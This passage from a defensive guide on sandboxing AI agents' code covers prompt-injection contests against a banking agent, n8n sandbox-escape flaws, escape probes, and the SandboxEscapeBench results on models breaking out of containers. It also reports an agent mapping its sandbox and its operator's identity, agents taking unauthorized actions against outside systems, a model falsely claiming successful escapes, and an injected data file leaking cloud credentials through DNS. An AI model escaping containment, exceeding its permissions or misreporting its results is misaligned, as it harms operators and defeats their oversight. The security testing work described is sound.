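The Open Agent Passport applies checks like these across different agents. A signed passport lists what an agent may do and sets limits, and a separate policy gives the rules for each kind of action. In the refund example from Uchibeke's paper, the policy requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, then rejects any refund over the agent's limit. The system also denies a call if it can't find a policy or the passport has expired.

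The paper reports a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making transfers. They succeeded in 74.6% of attempts under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a strict one. The strict policy gave the agent no permission to make payments at all, so although the check worked, the contest did not test whether it could distinguish good payments from bad ones.

Uchibeke's later benchmark, *APort Vault* (2026), is more informative. It replays 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models, with and without the check. On the three levels where the policy allowed payments only to certain recipients, 140 of 76,842 runs without the check resulted in a payment to a forbidden recipient. None of the 69,297 runs with the check did, although 25,370 of them still resulted in an allowed payment.

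One group of attacks used a forged message saying that a tool had already verified the recipient. The message led seven models to attempt a payment at least once, but the check blocked every such payment because it used only the recipient and the policy. A tool handler has the same advantage because it doesn't read the conversation that misled the model.

The large totals make the evidence look stronger than it is. Nearly half of the 140 forbidden payments came from one attacker's session, and the results can't rule out a failure rate of up to 0.38% per session. The benchmark used one payment tool in a simulated bank, and Uchibeke says the results don't extend to code execution. The attackers also had to go through a model, but hostile code in a worker can send thousands of malformed requests straight to the handler. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system, but released the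 data so others can check the main counts.

The design also assumes that every tool call goes through the check. With a code-execution tool, a check on the model's own calls may cover only one call, the request to run a program. The 20 lookups inside the program reach the host over the bridge, so the host has to check them there.

Each check took a median of 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, not counting network time. Checking 20 lookups one after another adds about a second. Simple checks inside the handler, like those in `getOrders`, take far less time.

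Neither result shows how often developers write correct policies. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on the policy author being honest and does not address mistakes in the policy. The passport system also checks each call separately, so it can miss a series of small payments that add up to a large one, or a permitted read followed by a permitted email. According to the paper, a draft of the next version adds running totals, which would help with the payments but not necessarily with the email.

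### Permissions that expire

In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) studies what happens when an agent keeps a permission it needed for only part of a job. The paper's system, PORTICO, gives a coding agent a small set of permissions at the start and lets it request others that the task's rules allow. Each extra permission is a handle, a reference that works only for a particular resource and action, and PORTICO cancels it when the subtask ends.

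PORTICO uses trusted events to determine when a subtask has ended, such as a test that PORTICO ran itself or a decision by a person. The agent can't end a subtask just by writing that it is complete.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. In ten runs where the agent tried to read a file again after the subtask had ended, PORTICO always refused and the other version always allowed it. PORTICO also blocked the writes in all six write tests, while the other version carried them out. The two designs nearly guarantee these results, so the tests confirm that cancellation works but don't show how often agents misuse old permissions.

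Permissions that expire also made the agent less successful. On one set of coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs (87%) with PORTICO, compared with 180 of 185 (97%) with a fixed list of allowed tools. Some runs failed because a permission was too narrow or the agent had no way to request the one it needed. When the agent had only its starting permissions and could not request more, its success rate fell to 21%, so temporary permissions let it complete most of the runs it would otherwise have failed.

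PORTICO assumes that every action goes through it and that it correctly identifies what each tool call will do. Identifying what a call will do is much harder for a shell command than for `get_orders`. If calls can run at the same time, the host also has to check the permission again just before each action takes effect. Santos-Grueiro didn't test databases.

*AgentCap* (2026) combines an expiry time with a call budget in a signed token. Before each action, a gateway checks that the token is still valid, has calls left and matches the agent, action and resource. An agent can pass a token to another agent, but the new token can't last longer or allow more calls than the original.

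A simpler system is enough for the refund job. If the host deletes the `run` record when the job ends, a late message has no tools, customers or budget attached to it, so the handler rejects it.

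## How n8n's task runners failed and what limited the damage

n8n is an open-source platform for automating work across many services, and companies also use it to build AI agents. A user builds a workflow out of steps called nodes. One of them, the Code node, runs JavaScript or Python that the user has written. n8n also stores credentials for the services it connects to. JFrog, a security company that found two of the flaws below, lists sales data, internal access systems and language-model APIs among the things those credentials can open, according to The Hacker News' *Two High-Severity n8n Flaws Allow Authenticated Remote Code Execution* (2026). Like the refund agent's server, n8n has to run untrusted code close to valuable secrets.

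The published task-runner flaws concern code from logged-in users with permission to edit workflows, and are not reports of a language model escaping. They are still relevant to agents because a sandbox has to contain code whoever wrote it. While operators wait to install a fix, n8n usually advises them to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. But a developer can't fully trust a model, because prompt injection can change what it writes.

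### Requester, broker and runner

n8n's *Set up task runners* describes three components. The Code node is the *requester*, which submits a task. The *broker*, part of the n8n process, offers the task to an available *runner*. The runner executes the code and sends the result back through the broker. Runner and broker communicate over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so that either end can send a message at any time. The n8n process is therefore the host, the runner is the worker, and the WebSocket is the message bridge.

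Some default settings matter for what went wrong later. According to n8n's *Task runners*, one runner can handle ten JavaScript tasks or five Python tasks at once, and it shuts down only after 15 seconds without work. On a busy server, many users' tasks may pass through the same runner. A single message can be as large as 1 GB because whole data sets may cross the bridge along with the code.

### Internal and external mode

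In internal mode, n8n starts the runner as a child process under the same user account as n8n. n8n now calls this arrangement "insecure by design" and warns that anyone who can edit a workflow could read the database, the encryption key, stored credentials and environment variables. Internal mode is still the default, but n8n has deprecated it from version 3.0 and plans to remove it. Instances that use it log a warning at startup. Version 1.x instances have even less protection if operators leave task runners off, because the Code node's scripts then run inside the main n8n process.

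In external mode, the runners run in a sidecar, a separate container alongside n8n's. A launcher in the sidecar starts them when tasks arrive. n8n's sample configuration mounts the n8n data directory only in the main container, and the launcher passes the runners only the environment variables listed in its configuration file.

The sidecar's environment still contains the shared token that runners use to connect to the broker, and the sample configuration doesn't cut off the sidecar's network access. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends further steps, including an account with almost no permissions, a read-only file system and an image without a shell or package manager.

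### Escapes from the language restrictions

A hostile program has to get past restrictions on the language itself before it reaches the boundary around the runner. For Python, n8n checks the program's structure before running it, blocks all imports by default and forbids 18 built-ins, including the one that opens files. Filters like these are fragile, as vm2's record shows, and researchers kept finding ways around n8n's.

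n8n had already replaced one Python sandbox. Until version 2.0.0, the Code node ran Python in Pyodide by default, and a flaw there let code run commands with the n8n process's own privileges. The Hacker News' *New n8n Vulnerability (9.9 CVSS) Lets Authenticated Users Execute System Commands* (2026) reports that version 2.0.0 fixed the flaw and made the Python task runner the default. Escapes from the task runners then followed throughout the first half of 2026.

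| Flaw | Published | Language | Severity out of 10 | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-0863 | 18 January | Python | 8.5 or 9.9 (older scale) | 1.123.14, 2.3.5, 2.4.2 |
| CVE-2026-25115 | 4 February | Python | 9.9 (older scale) | 2.4.8 |
| CVE-2026-27494 | 25 February | Python | 9.9 (older scale), 7.1 (newer) | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-27495 | 25 February | JavaScript | 9.4 (newer scale) | 1.123.22, 2.9.3, 2.10.1 |
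| CVE-2026-42234 | 4 May | Python | 7.1 (newer scale) | 1.123.32, 2.17.4, 2.18.1 |
| CVE-2026-49444 | June | Python | 8.5 (older scale), 7.1 (newer) | 1.123.48, 2.21.8, 2.22.4 |

The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worst. GCVE's database entry *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) shows that JFrog scored the January flaw 8.5 because it considered the attack difficult, while NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, rated the attack easy and scored the flaw 9.9. OSV's *GHSA-mmgg-m5j7-f83h* (2026) lists two scores for CVE-2026-27494. The lower one counts only stolen information, even though the entry warns that an attacker could run code. An operator learns more from the description of what escaped code can reach, which depends on the mode.

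### The same escape in both modes

With the January flaw, a program that escaped in internal mode could take over the whole n8n instance. In external mode it ran inside the sidecar, where GCVE describes the impact as significantly smaller. NVD's *CVE-2026-27495 Detail*, on JavaScript, and *CVE-2026-27494 Detail*, on Python, say that an escape could fully compromise the n8n host in internal mode, but in external mode the attacker might reach or interfere with other tasks on the same runner. For the flaw published on 4 February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-25115* (2026) says that external mode justifies lowering the rating from critical to high.

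These comparisons are judgements from security notices, and nobody has published a test of the same attacks against both modes. But they follow from the design, because an internal runner shares n8n's user account while an external one runs inside a container.

The later notices can make an n8n instance in internal mode seem safer than it is. OSV's *CVE-2026-42234* (2026), GitLab's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) and *CVE-2026-49444* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, all describe code execution "on the task runner container". An instance in internal mode has no such container. According to n8n's documentation, code that escapes there gets the same access as n8n.

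An escaped program can also do serious damage to other tasks on the same runner. Suppose the refund agent serves many shops and runs its programs in n8n's Code node in external mode. One runner could be running Python jobs for five shops at once. If the first shop's program escapes, it can't open n8n's credential store, but it may be able to read the other four shops' orders or change their totals. n8n's description of the sidecar as "a fully isolated environment" is too strong, because the sidecar separates tasks from n8n but not from each other.

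### Memory left over from earlier tasks

A program can also read secrets without escaping the sandbox. Node.js normally clears a block of memory before giving it to a program, but it also has a faster method that skips this step, so the block may still contain data the process stored there earlier. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-61917 Detail* (2026), n8n's task runner let untrusted code use this method from version 1.65.0 until n8n fixed the flaw in version 1.114.3. The code could read data from earlier requests and tasks, including secrets and tokens.

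A flaw of the same kind then turned up in later versions. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27496* (2026), published on 25 March 2026, describes JavaScript tasks that could obtain uncleared memory. The flaw scores 7.1 on the newer scale and 6.5 on the older one. It is unclear from the notices whether the first fix missed a route or a later change opened a new one. Versions 1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1 fixed both this flaw and the two escapes published in February, so operators who had updated for the escapes were protected a month before this flaw became public.

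n8n suggests external mode as a stopgap here too, since it limits the leak to data in the external runner's process. The benefit is probably smaller than it is for an escape. An internal runner is also a separate process from n8n, so in both modes the uncleared memory should be the runner's own. That memory may still hold other users' data, because a runner keeps working through tasks until it has been idle for 15 seconds.

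### An advisory that contradicts itself

In June 2026, n8n fixed a flaw (GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp) that let Python code get past the structure check and reach the internals of the module that runs tasks. The flaw could expose the runner's environment variables, depending on the `N8N_BLOCK_RUNNER_ENV_ACCESS` setting. Its severity score is only 5.0 on the older scale and 5.3 on the newer one.

GitLab's *GHSA-jwm3-qcfw-c5pp* (2026) is inconsistent about that setting. One sentence places the exposure on instances where the setting is `false`, but the next limits the whole issue to instances where it is `true`.

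n8n's documentation makes the first sentence more plausible. The default, `true`, blocks Python code from reading the runner's environment, and `false` allows it. MITRE's *CVE-2026-56777* (2026), the official record of the flaw, also separates the two effects. Any self-hosted instance with the Python runner enabled was open to the bypass, but the variables leaked only where the setting allowed access. The second sentence in the advisory is therefore probably a mistake. Operators should check n8n's original advisory for a correction, and in the meantime install version 2.25.7 or 2.26.2 whichever value they use.

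An operator might choose `false` because a workflow needs an API key from the environment. Anyone who can write Python in the Code node can then read the key, even on a fully patched instance.

n8n also recommends a rule in AppArmor, a Linux security feature, that stops code in the sidecar from reading processes' variables through the file system. Without such a rule, a program that escapes the language restrictions may find the launcher's variables, including the token for the broker.

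### Expressions that never reached the runner

n8n also runs user-written code outside the Code node. Workflow fields can contain short JavaScript expressions, for example to insert a customer's email address into a message. n8n evaluates these with a separate component, and flaws in that component were worse because the expressions didn't run inside a task runner.

CVE-2026-25049, which has a severity score of 9.4, is the clearest case. The security company Pillar Security used it to take complete control of a server and obtain all environment variables, stored credentials, cloud keys and configuration files, according to Arghire's *Critical N8n Sandbox Escape Could Lead to Server Compromise*. Pillar reported the flaw on 21 December. n8n released a fix two days later, and Pillar bypassed it the next day. By Pillar's account, version 2.4.0 blocked both the original attack and the bypass.

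JFrog found another expression flaw, CVE-2026-1470, with a severity score of 9.9, which n8n fixed in versions 1.123.17, 2.4.5 and 2.5.1. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical and High Severity n8n Sandbox Flaws Allow RCE* reports that JFrog considered it particularly severe because the code ran directly in n8n's main process. In July, the firm Security Joes found another flaw, with a score of 8.7, while looking for a way around a February fix. Its researchers noted that the flaw depended on two gaps that n8n's tests didn't cover. The Hacker News' *n8n Sandbox Escape Lets Workflow Editors Run OS Commands* (2026) reports that escaped code could obtain the encryption key and decrypt the stored credentials. Security Joes had seen no attacks using the flaw when it wrote its report, and n8n fixed it in versions 2.31.5 and 2.32.1.

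An operator who had moved every Code node task into a sidecar was still exposed to all of these. An agent with a well-built worker can have the same problem. Suppose the refund agent lets the model write a formula for the manager's report, and the host evaluates it with a template library. If the library can run code, code in the formula runs outside the microVM, on the host that holds the payments key. A developer therefore has to list every place where the host interprets text from the model, including templates, formulas and search filters, and move each one into the worker or replace it with something that can't run code.

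### What each measure would have contained

The advisories directly support the claims about containers in the table below. The other entries follow from how each measure works, assuming a developer applies it alone.

| Failure | Empty environment | Separate user account | Container | Fresh runner for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape from language restrictions | Hides only the runner's own variables | Protects n8n's private files and process | Protects n8n, but not other tasks in the container | Removes earlier tasks' data, but doesn't protect n8n |
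| Leftover memory | Removes inherited secrets, but not task data | No effect within the runner | Limits the leak to the runner's data | Contains it |
| Disclosure of the runner's variables | Contains it | No effect | Protects n8n's variables, but not the runner's | No effect if each runner starts with the same variables |
| Expression flaw in the host | No effect | No effect | No effect on n8n's own secrets | No effect |

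A separate user account would have prevented much of the damage that escapes could do in internal mode. It protects less than a container does, because the program can still read any file that all accounts can read.

A fresh runner protects tasks from each other only if it has its own container or virtual machine, as in the refund agent's design. If several fresh runners share one sidecar and account at the same time, a program that escapes from one may be able to read the others.

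n8n's settings allow only part of that separation. An operator can limit a runner to one task at a time, but the next task may still get the same runner if it arrives within 15 seconds. Customers whose data must stay apart therefore need separate n8n instances, each with its own sidecar.

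## Writing escape probes

The researchers who found n8n's July flaw traced it to two gaps in the project's tests. Developers need tests that try to break the worker, the bridge and the tool handlers. An *escape probe* is a small program that runs in the worker, tries one thing the sandbox should prevent and records what happened. Probes show what code can do with the contents of the worker, which the earlier check from inside it only listed.

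### The four parts of a probe

Before running a probe, the developer writes down the property they are claiming, the attempt, the expected result and the evidence to keep. Here is a probe for the refund worker:

```
{
  "claim": "Code in the worker cannot resolve names",
  "attempt": "Look up p7341.probe.example",
  "expected": "The lookup fails and never reaches our DNS server",
  "evidence": ["error in the worker", "log of our DNS server"]
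}
```

The claim a probe tests has to be narrow enough for a single attempt to disprove it, so "The worker is isolated" is too broad.

At least one piece of evidence should come from outside the worker. For example, when a probe looks up a domain name that doesn't exist, the program gets an error whether the lookup was blocked or reached the tester's DNS server. If it reached the server, any secret hidden in the name has already leaked. The tester can tell the two cases apart only by checking the server's log. For each probe, *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) records the commands, tool calls, file changes and any other signals needed to decide whether the unsafe action happened.

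A short list of probes can be enough. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) used a sandbox to hide test answers from the agents it measured. Its probes tried to read the parent process's environment, write files, start processes, open connections and load forbidden modules. The sandbox had to refuse these attempts and keep a planted marker hidden. Every check had to pass before the experiment that relied on it could begin. The probes also included forged success messages, a useful precaution when test software relies on what the worker prints.

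A probe can also fail because of a simple mistake, such as a misspelt address, and the result looks the same as a successful defence. To check for this, the developer runs a *positive control*, which is the same probe in a place where it ought to succeed. For the lookup, the developer starts the same microVM image with a network card attached. If the lookup fails there too, the probe is broken, and its earlier failure is not evidence that the sandbox works. The control should differ from the real test in only one setting and run on a test machine that holds no real secrets.

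### Seven questions for the refund worker

The table groups probes by the question they answer. The expected results apply to the refund agent's microVM and would differ for another design.

| Question | Attempt | Expected result | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the code see the host's variables, files or processes? | List variable names; look for a marker file and a marker process on the host | Only `LANG`; no markers | The same program as an ordinary child process of a test host |
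| Can it load modules it shouldn't have? | Load the host's database library | Not installed | The same line in the host's own image |
| Can it start programs without limit? | Start 20 at once | The limit of 16 processes stops the rest | The same test with a higher limit |
| Can it open a connection or resolve a name? | Contact a server the tester runs, by address and by name | No contact | The same image with a network card |
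| Can it affect another run? | Leave a marker in one run and look for it in the next | No marker | Both halves in one worker |
| Can it outlast its time limit? | Loop forever and ignore requests to stop | Everything ends at 30 seconds | The same loop with a limit of 60 seconds |
| Can it send a request no stub would make? | Ask for a customer outside the job | A fixed error and no database query | The same message with a permitted customer |

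An escape probe should report every name it can find, though developers tend to look only for passwords. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) let an OpenClaw agent explore its own sandbox after blocking external network access, apart from internal proxies to language models. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, mapped part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the research. It got some of this from domain names in the network settings and security certificates. These details don't give access to an account, but they would help an attacker choose the next target or write a convincing email.

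Whether a probe should test module imports depends on the boundary. Python's networking module is harmless in a microVM with no network card, so the developer can allow the import and test whether a connection succeeds instead. In filtered Python or a restricted JavaScript context, the list of permitted modules is part of the boundary, and the developer can turn each published flaw in n8n or vm2 into a regression test, which checks that an old fault hasn't come back.

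Network probes should avoid libraries that follow the sandbox's settings. Some sandboxes direct web traffic through a proxy by setting an environment variable, which hostile code can ignore. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a draft scheme for scoring agent sandboxes. Controls that code can ignore get 1 out of 4 for strength, while rules that the kernel enforces and nobody can undo once they apply get 3. A probe that opens its connection directly will show which kind of control the developer has.

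The same scheme has a layer for whether the operator can see what the code did, which none of the seven questions covers. The developer can add it with little extra work by checking, after each probe, that the host's log recorded the attempt.

Testing whether one run can affect another takes two programs. The first leaves a file in the scratch directory, changes a built-in function and tries to leave a process running, and the second checks for all three. The developer should repeat the test with both programs running at once, because simultaneous jobs can interfere with each other even if the host cleans up perfectly afterwards.

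A program that has outlasted its time limit may have no way to report it. The probe can therefore send the host a number every second, so that the last number to arrive shows when the probe stopped. It should also start a child process that does the same, since killing a process often leaves its children running.

For the bridge, the tester writes messages straight to the channel, as hostile code would. Useful messages include an unknown tool name, an extra field, a repeated id, a request far over the size limit and a 26th lookup when the job allows 25. The tester then checks the database's query log to confirm that the rejected messages triggered no queries, because a badly ordered handler might query the database first and return an error afterwards.

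### SandboxEval and the Dyff platform

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete published set of such probes, with 51 tests written by hand in Python for Linux. Machine-learning researchers, software engineers and infrastructure specialists chose the scenarios together. The tests address the stage of an AI evaluation that runs a model's code to score it, which poses the same problem as a code-execution tool.

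The team tried the tests on a running copy of Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems. Dyff runs each piece of untrusted code in its own container under an ordinary user account, with gVisor between the container and the host's kernel. A network rule blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses that Kubernetes needs. Dyff also limits time and resources and supplies data as read-only copies.

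| Category | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| System information | 10 | Code could read seven kinds, including environment variables, but not sensors, other users or other users' processes |
| Directories | 6 | Code could list the working, parent and root directories |
| File metadata | 3 | Code could read owners, permissions and attributes |
| File structure | 7 | Changes possible only in `/proc` and `/tmp` |
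| File contents | 6 | Code could read files in seven system directories, but not the administrator's home directory |
| File privileges | 4 | Attempts to change owners or permissions failed |
| External communications | 8 | All denied |
| Dangerous operations | 7 | All denied |

Much of what the code could read was harmless. A program needs its language's files, and the system details described the container rather than the host. The environment variables were more serious because they included keys, IP addresses and hashes. The discovery led the Dyff team to review whether the container needed these variables. gVisor and a strict network rule did not protect the values, because Dyff itself had put them inside the sandbox. Testing only the network would not have revealed the problem.

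The eight communication tests tried a ping, a name lookup, web requests, file transfers, a remote login, an email, a text message and cloud storage. All eight failed on Dyff but worked when the team ran them directly on a research laptop. The tests that shut down or restart the machine also worked on the laptop.

The laptop therefore served as a positive control, showing that the test code worked and that the accounts for the messaging and storage services were valid. But a laptop differs from Dyff's container in many ways besides the network rule. If the container lacked the package that one test needs to send a text message, that test would fail there even with network access. Running the tests in Dyff's own image with the network rule lifted would have been a stronger control.

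### Four outcomes instead of "Denied"

SandboxEval's "Denied" results can be hard to interpret. Rabin and colleagues record "Accessed" when the code returns what the tester expected, "Unknown" when the outcome is unclear, and "Denied" when the code either meets a permission error or doesn't return the expected result. Dyff's sensor test was recorded as "Denied", but a container in the cloud may have no battery or fan to report on, so the sandbox may not have blocked anything.

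Probes can often fail because of their own bugs, as happened when the team tried to generate tests automatically. It asked three versions of Code Llama, a family of small code-writing models from 2023, for ten programs per scenario. On average, only 16.47% were valid Python, rising to 40.13% after the team removed explanations mixed in with the code. Many of the valid programs still lacked imports or used dummy inputs. Under the "Denied" rule, a program that crashed on its first line could have counted as a success for the sandbox. The team used its handwritten tests instead. Current models write far better code, but their probes still need positive controls.

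The other weakness is that the team didn't carry out some of the actions it scored. For changes to files, it inferred the result from the user's access rights. For several dangerous operations, it used a milder substitute, such as a blocked connection in place of a flood of web requests. The team acknowledges that these substitutes guarantee nothing. The caution made sense because the environment might have been badly configured, but a file's permissions may allow writing while a read-only disk prevents it. The file counts also look odd, with 5,901 writable files and 527 readable ones. A developer who got such figures should explain them before relying on either.

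A disposable virtual machine removes the need to guess, because a probe there can really delete files or fill the disk. The developer can then give every probe one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When to record it | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | The probe made its attempt, outside evidence shows no effect, and the positive control succeeded | Keep the probe and run it after every change |
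| Succeeded | The evidence shows that the forbidden thing happened | Fix the sandbox |
| Probe broken | The positive control failed, or the probe stopped before making its attempt | Repair the probe and run it again |
| Unknown | The evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the worker crashed | Investigate, and don't release the change yet |

Under this scheme, reading Dyff's environment variables counts as "succeeded". The network tests count as "blocked", with some doubt because of the laptop. Sensors and any operation the team only inferred count as "unknown". Fewer results look reassuring this way, but the developer knows which ones need more work.

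### Letting a model search for a way out

Fixed probes test only what their author thought of. A language model with a shell can look around, form a guess, try it and change its approach. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), by a team from AISI and the University of Oxford, introduces SandboxEscapeBench to measure how well models can escape container sandboxes.

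In the benchmark, the model works in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. A file on the virtual machine, outside the container, holds a short secret text called a flag. The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and ask it to get out and read the flag. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, away from the researchers' real systems. A run counts as a success only if the model submits the exact text of the flag.

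The researchers planted a known weakness in each of the 18 tasks. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software or settings used to run a container, and six involve the kernel. The researchers rated the tasks by how long a security professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one to two hours). They also wrote a reference solution for each task and ran it as a positive control, to confirm that the task could be solved even if no model solved it.

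In the first round, each model had five runs at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its runs and Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18%. The paper gives Claude Opus 4.5's success rate as both 49% and 56%, but only 49% fits the model's results by difficulty level. The largest models usually solved tasks at levels 1 and 2, which mostly involve configuration mistakes. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and neither solved any tasks at levels 4 or 5.

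Newer models passed that ceiling within a few months, when the team tested them with up to 100 million tokens per run. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, so the public benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. The new runs had 40 times the token budget, so the improvement doesn't come from the model alone. In the first round, each doubling of the budget had raised the success rate by about the same amount.

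Mythos Preview still failed in 14 individual runs, and in all 14 the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's own attempts damaged it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape, because in real use it would attract attention and end the attack. That is fair for scoring a model, but a developer judging a sandbox should record such a run as "unknown", since code that crashes the machine around its container has affected something outside the container.

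The tasks contain planted weaknesses, so a model that solves all 18 has shown that it can find and use known mistakes when they are present. The paper warns against reading the scores as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended production system. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* also reports that every successful breakout in the first round used an already published flaw. The results still matter in practice because the easiest tasks resemble mistakes that developers often make in a hurry. Marchand and colleagues recommend treating an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

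Weaknesses that nobody planted also turn up. During development of SandboxEscapeBench, models found four unintended ways out, each of which the designers had to close. Rashidi describes a category for coding agents at the 2026 Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, where entrants demonstrated real flaws in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that worked only with the agent's permission checks turned off. famesystems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) relays a report from a researcher at the security firm Trail of Bits that an OpenAI model had got out of his usual virtual machine three times.

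In 2026 agents under test also reached real outside systems. According to Paubox's *ai safety institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AISI reported 19 malicious actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose and switched off the model providers' cyber safeguards, so its runs don't show that agents broke through a blocked connection.

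### Running a search against one's own worker

A developer can copy the nested design by running the refund worker as it runs in production, but on a test machine with made-up orders, no real credentials and no route to the internet or the company's network. The developer puts the flag on that machine, outside the worker. If the model reads the flag, the sandbox has failed, but the outer machine still contains the damage.

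The developer should tell the model how the sandbox works. Marchand and colleagues gave two models a hint naming the weakness in each task, and Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, but GPT-5's hardly changed. A real attacker may know the design from public documentation or leaked settings, so hiding it from the model mostly makes the test easier for the sandbox to pass.

A search also needs a positive control, so the developer can plant one known weakness in a copy of the worker. If the model can't find that weakness with the same instructions and budget, its failure to find anything in the real worker is weak evidence that it is secure. Planting a weakness that is harder to find makes the control more demanding.

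The model's own account of a run isn't evidence. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 86.7% of the SandboxEscapeBench runs it failed. Other models gave up, including GPT-5.2, which stopped before using its full budget in 92.3% of its failed runs and refused 4 of the 18 tasks in its first reply. The developer has to read the transcripts of failed runs and exclude runs in which the model refused or made no serious attempt. The developer also has to read the transcripts of successful runs to see whether the model found the planted weakness or a new one.

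### What zero successes prove

Suppose the model makes five serious attempts against the refund worker and never reads the flag. This is only weak evidence that the flag is out of reach. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The developer wants the largest *p* that could still plausibly produce a row of failures. The usual convention is to rule out any value that would give this result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

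*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that fails to escape in five attempts might therefore still escape the sandbox almost half the time. For larger numbers of attempts, 3 divided by *n* gives nearly the same answer. Many runs in the first round of SandboxEscapeBench cost about a dollar each, so most companies can afford 299 attempts at that price, but runs of 100 million tokens cost far more.

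Even a 1% bound may be too weak. An attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of escaping at least once. An agent that handles thousands of support tickets a day gives outsiders that many tries, so whether a bound is low enough depends on how many hostile programs the worker might run.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. A fixed probe breaks the first assumption, because running the same deterministic program 299 times mostly repeats one result. The bound suits attempts that vary, such as fresh runs of a model that explores in a different order each time. Broken, abandoned and unknown runs don't count towards *n*.

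The bound also applies only to the attacker and budget that the developer tested. In the first round, each model had 25 runs at SandboxEscapeBench's five tasks at levels 4 and 5. For 25 failures, the formula gives an upper bound of 11% on the average success rate across those tasks. That bound was fair for Opus 4.5 with 2.5 million tokens, but it did not hold for Mythos Preview, which solved all five tasks with 100 million.

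Vendors' results need the same details. Punto Informatico's *Perplexity SPACE* reports that in September none of the models tested used techniques like those used against Hugging Face to escape SPACE, a sandbox that the AI search company Perplexity built on small virtual machines. The claim could rest on 5 runs, which would put the 95% upper confidence bound on the escape rate at 45%, or on 5,000, which would put it at 0.06%. A buyer should ask for the number of serious attempts, the models, the budget per attempt and what the models knew about the sandbox, then ask for new runs when a stronger model appears.

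## Testing whether secrets can be reached

An escape probe tests the isolation boundary, but a secret can leak while the boundary holds. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, for example, runs agents' code in microVMs. AWS warns that any code inside a microVM can get the credentials of its assigned cloud role from the metadata service. According to AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the metadata service works this way whatever network mode the developer chooses for the code interpreter. Code can read those credentials without escaping the microVM, just as it could read the keys in Dyff's environment variables.

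An escape does not always expose secrets. If the refund program breaks out of its microVM onto a machine that runs only workers, the developer has a serious problem, but the program may find no passwords there.

Developers therefore need a second set of tests that start from the secrets. These tests use *canary secrets*, which are unique random values planted where real secrets would be. If a canary turns up anywhere else, it has leaked, and its value shows where it leaked from.

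### Reading, using and sending a secret

Code in the worker may be able to read a secret, use it through a tool or cause it to leave the system. The code can have any one of these abilities without the others, so each needs its own test.

| Result | Refund example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The worker can read the secret | Someone mounted the settings file, which contains the backup storage key | Plant a canary in the file and have a probe look for it |
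| The worker can use the secret through a tool | `get_orders` queries the database with a password the program never sees | Send every kind of request the bridge accepts, then check the test database's log |
| The secret can leave | The host adds a token to a request and sends it to an address the program chose | Run a server at that address and search what arrives |

The refund worker is supposed to use the database password for its 20 lookups, so the test for use checks for any use of it beyond those lookups. As the last example shows, a secret can leak even if the worker never reads it.

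Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested whether credentials could be read, used or sent to the wrong service in a product made by their own company, Corvic. The product adds credentials to web requests outside the sandbox. The team wrote down the expected result of each of its 16 probes in advance, and all 16 results matched. Probes for readable secrets found none in 20 environment variables or 12 common locations for credential files. A program without a credential still got an authenticated reply from GitHub, so it could use a credential it did not hold. To check whether credentials were sent to the wrong service, the team called three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and no token came back.

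The GitHub request served as the positive control. But the test was small, and the team searched for text that looked like common tokens, so it could have missed a token in an unfamiliar format. A canary avoids this problem because the tester knows the exact value to search for. Kenney and colleagues also didn't test redirects.

The team also rated each risk with and without the product, on a scale that runs up to 25. The risk from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the risk from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a credential doesn't limit what it can be used to do.

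One attack on AgentCore's code interpreter combined all three abilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* reports that researchers hid instructions in a data file, and the code generated from them used the interpreter's cloud role to read stored files, including credentials. The code then sent the contents out through DNS lookups while the environment still showed network access as disabled. BeyondTrust (2026), whose researchers found the problem, says AWS has since closed this route.

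### Planting the canaries

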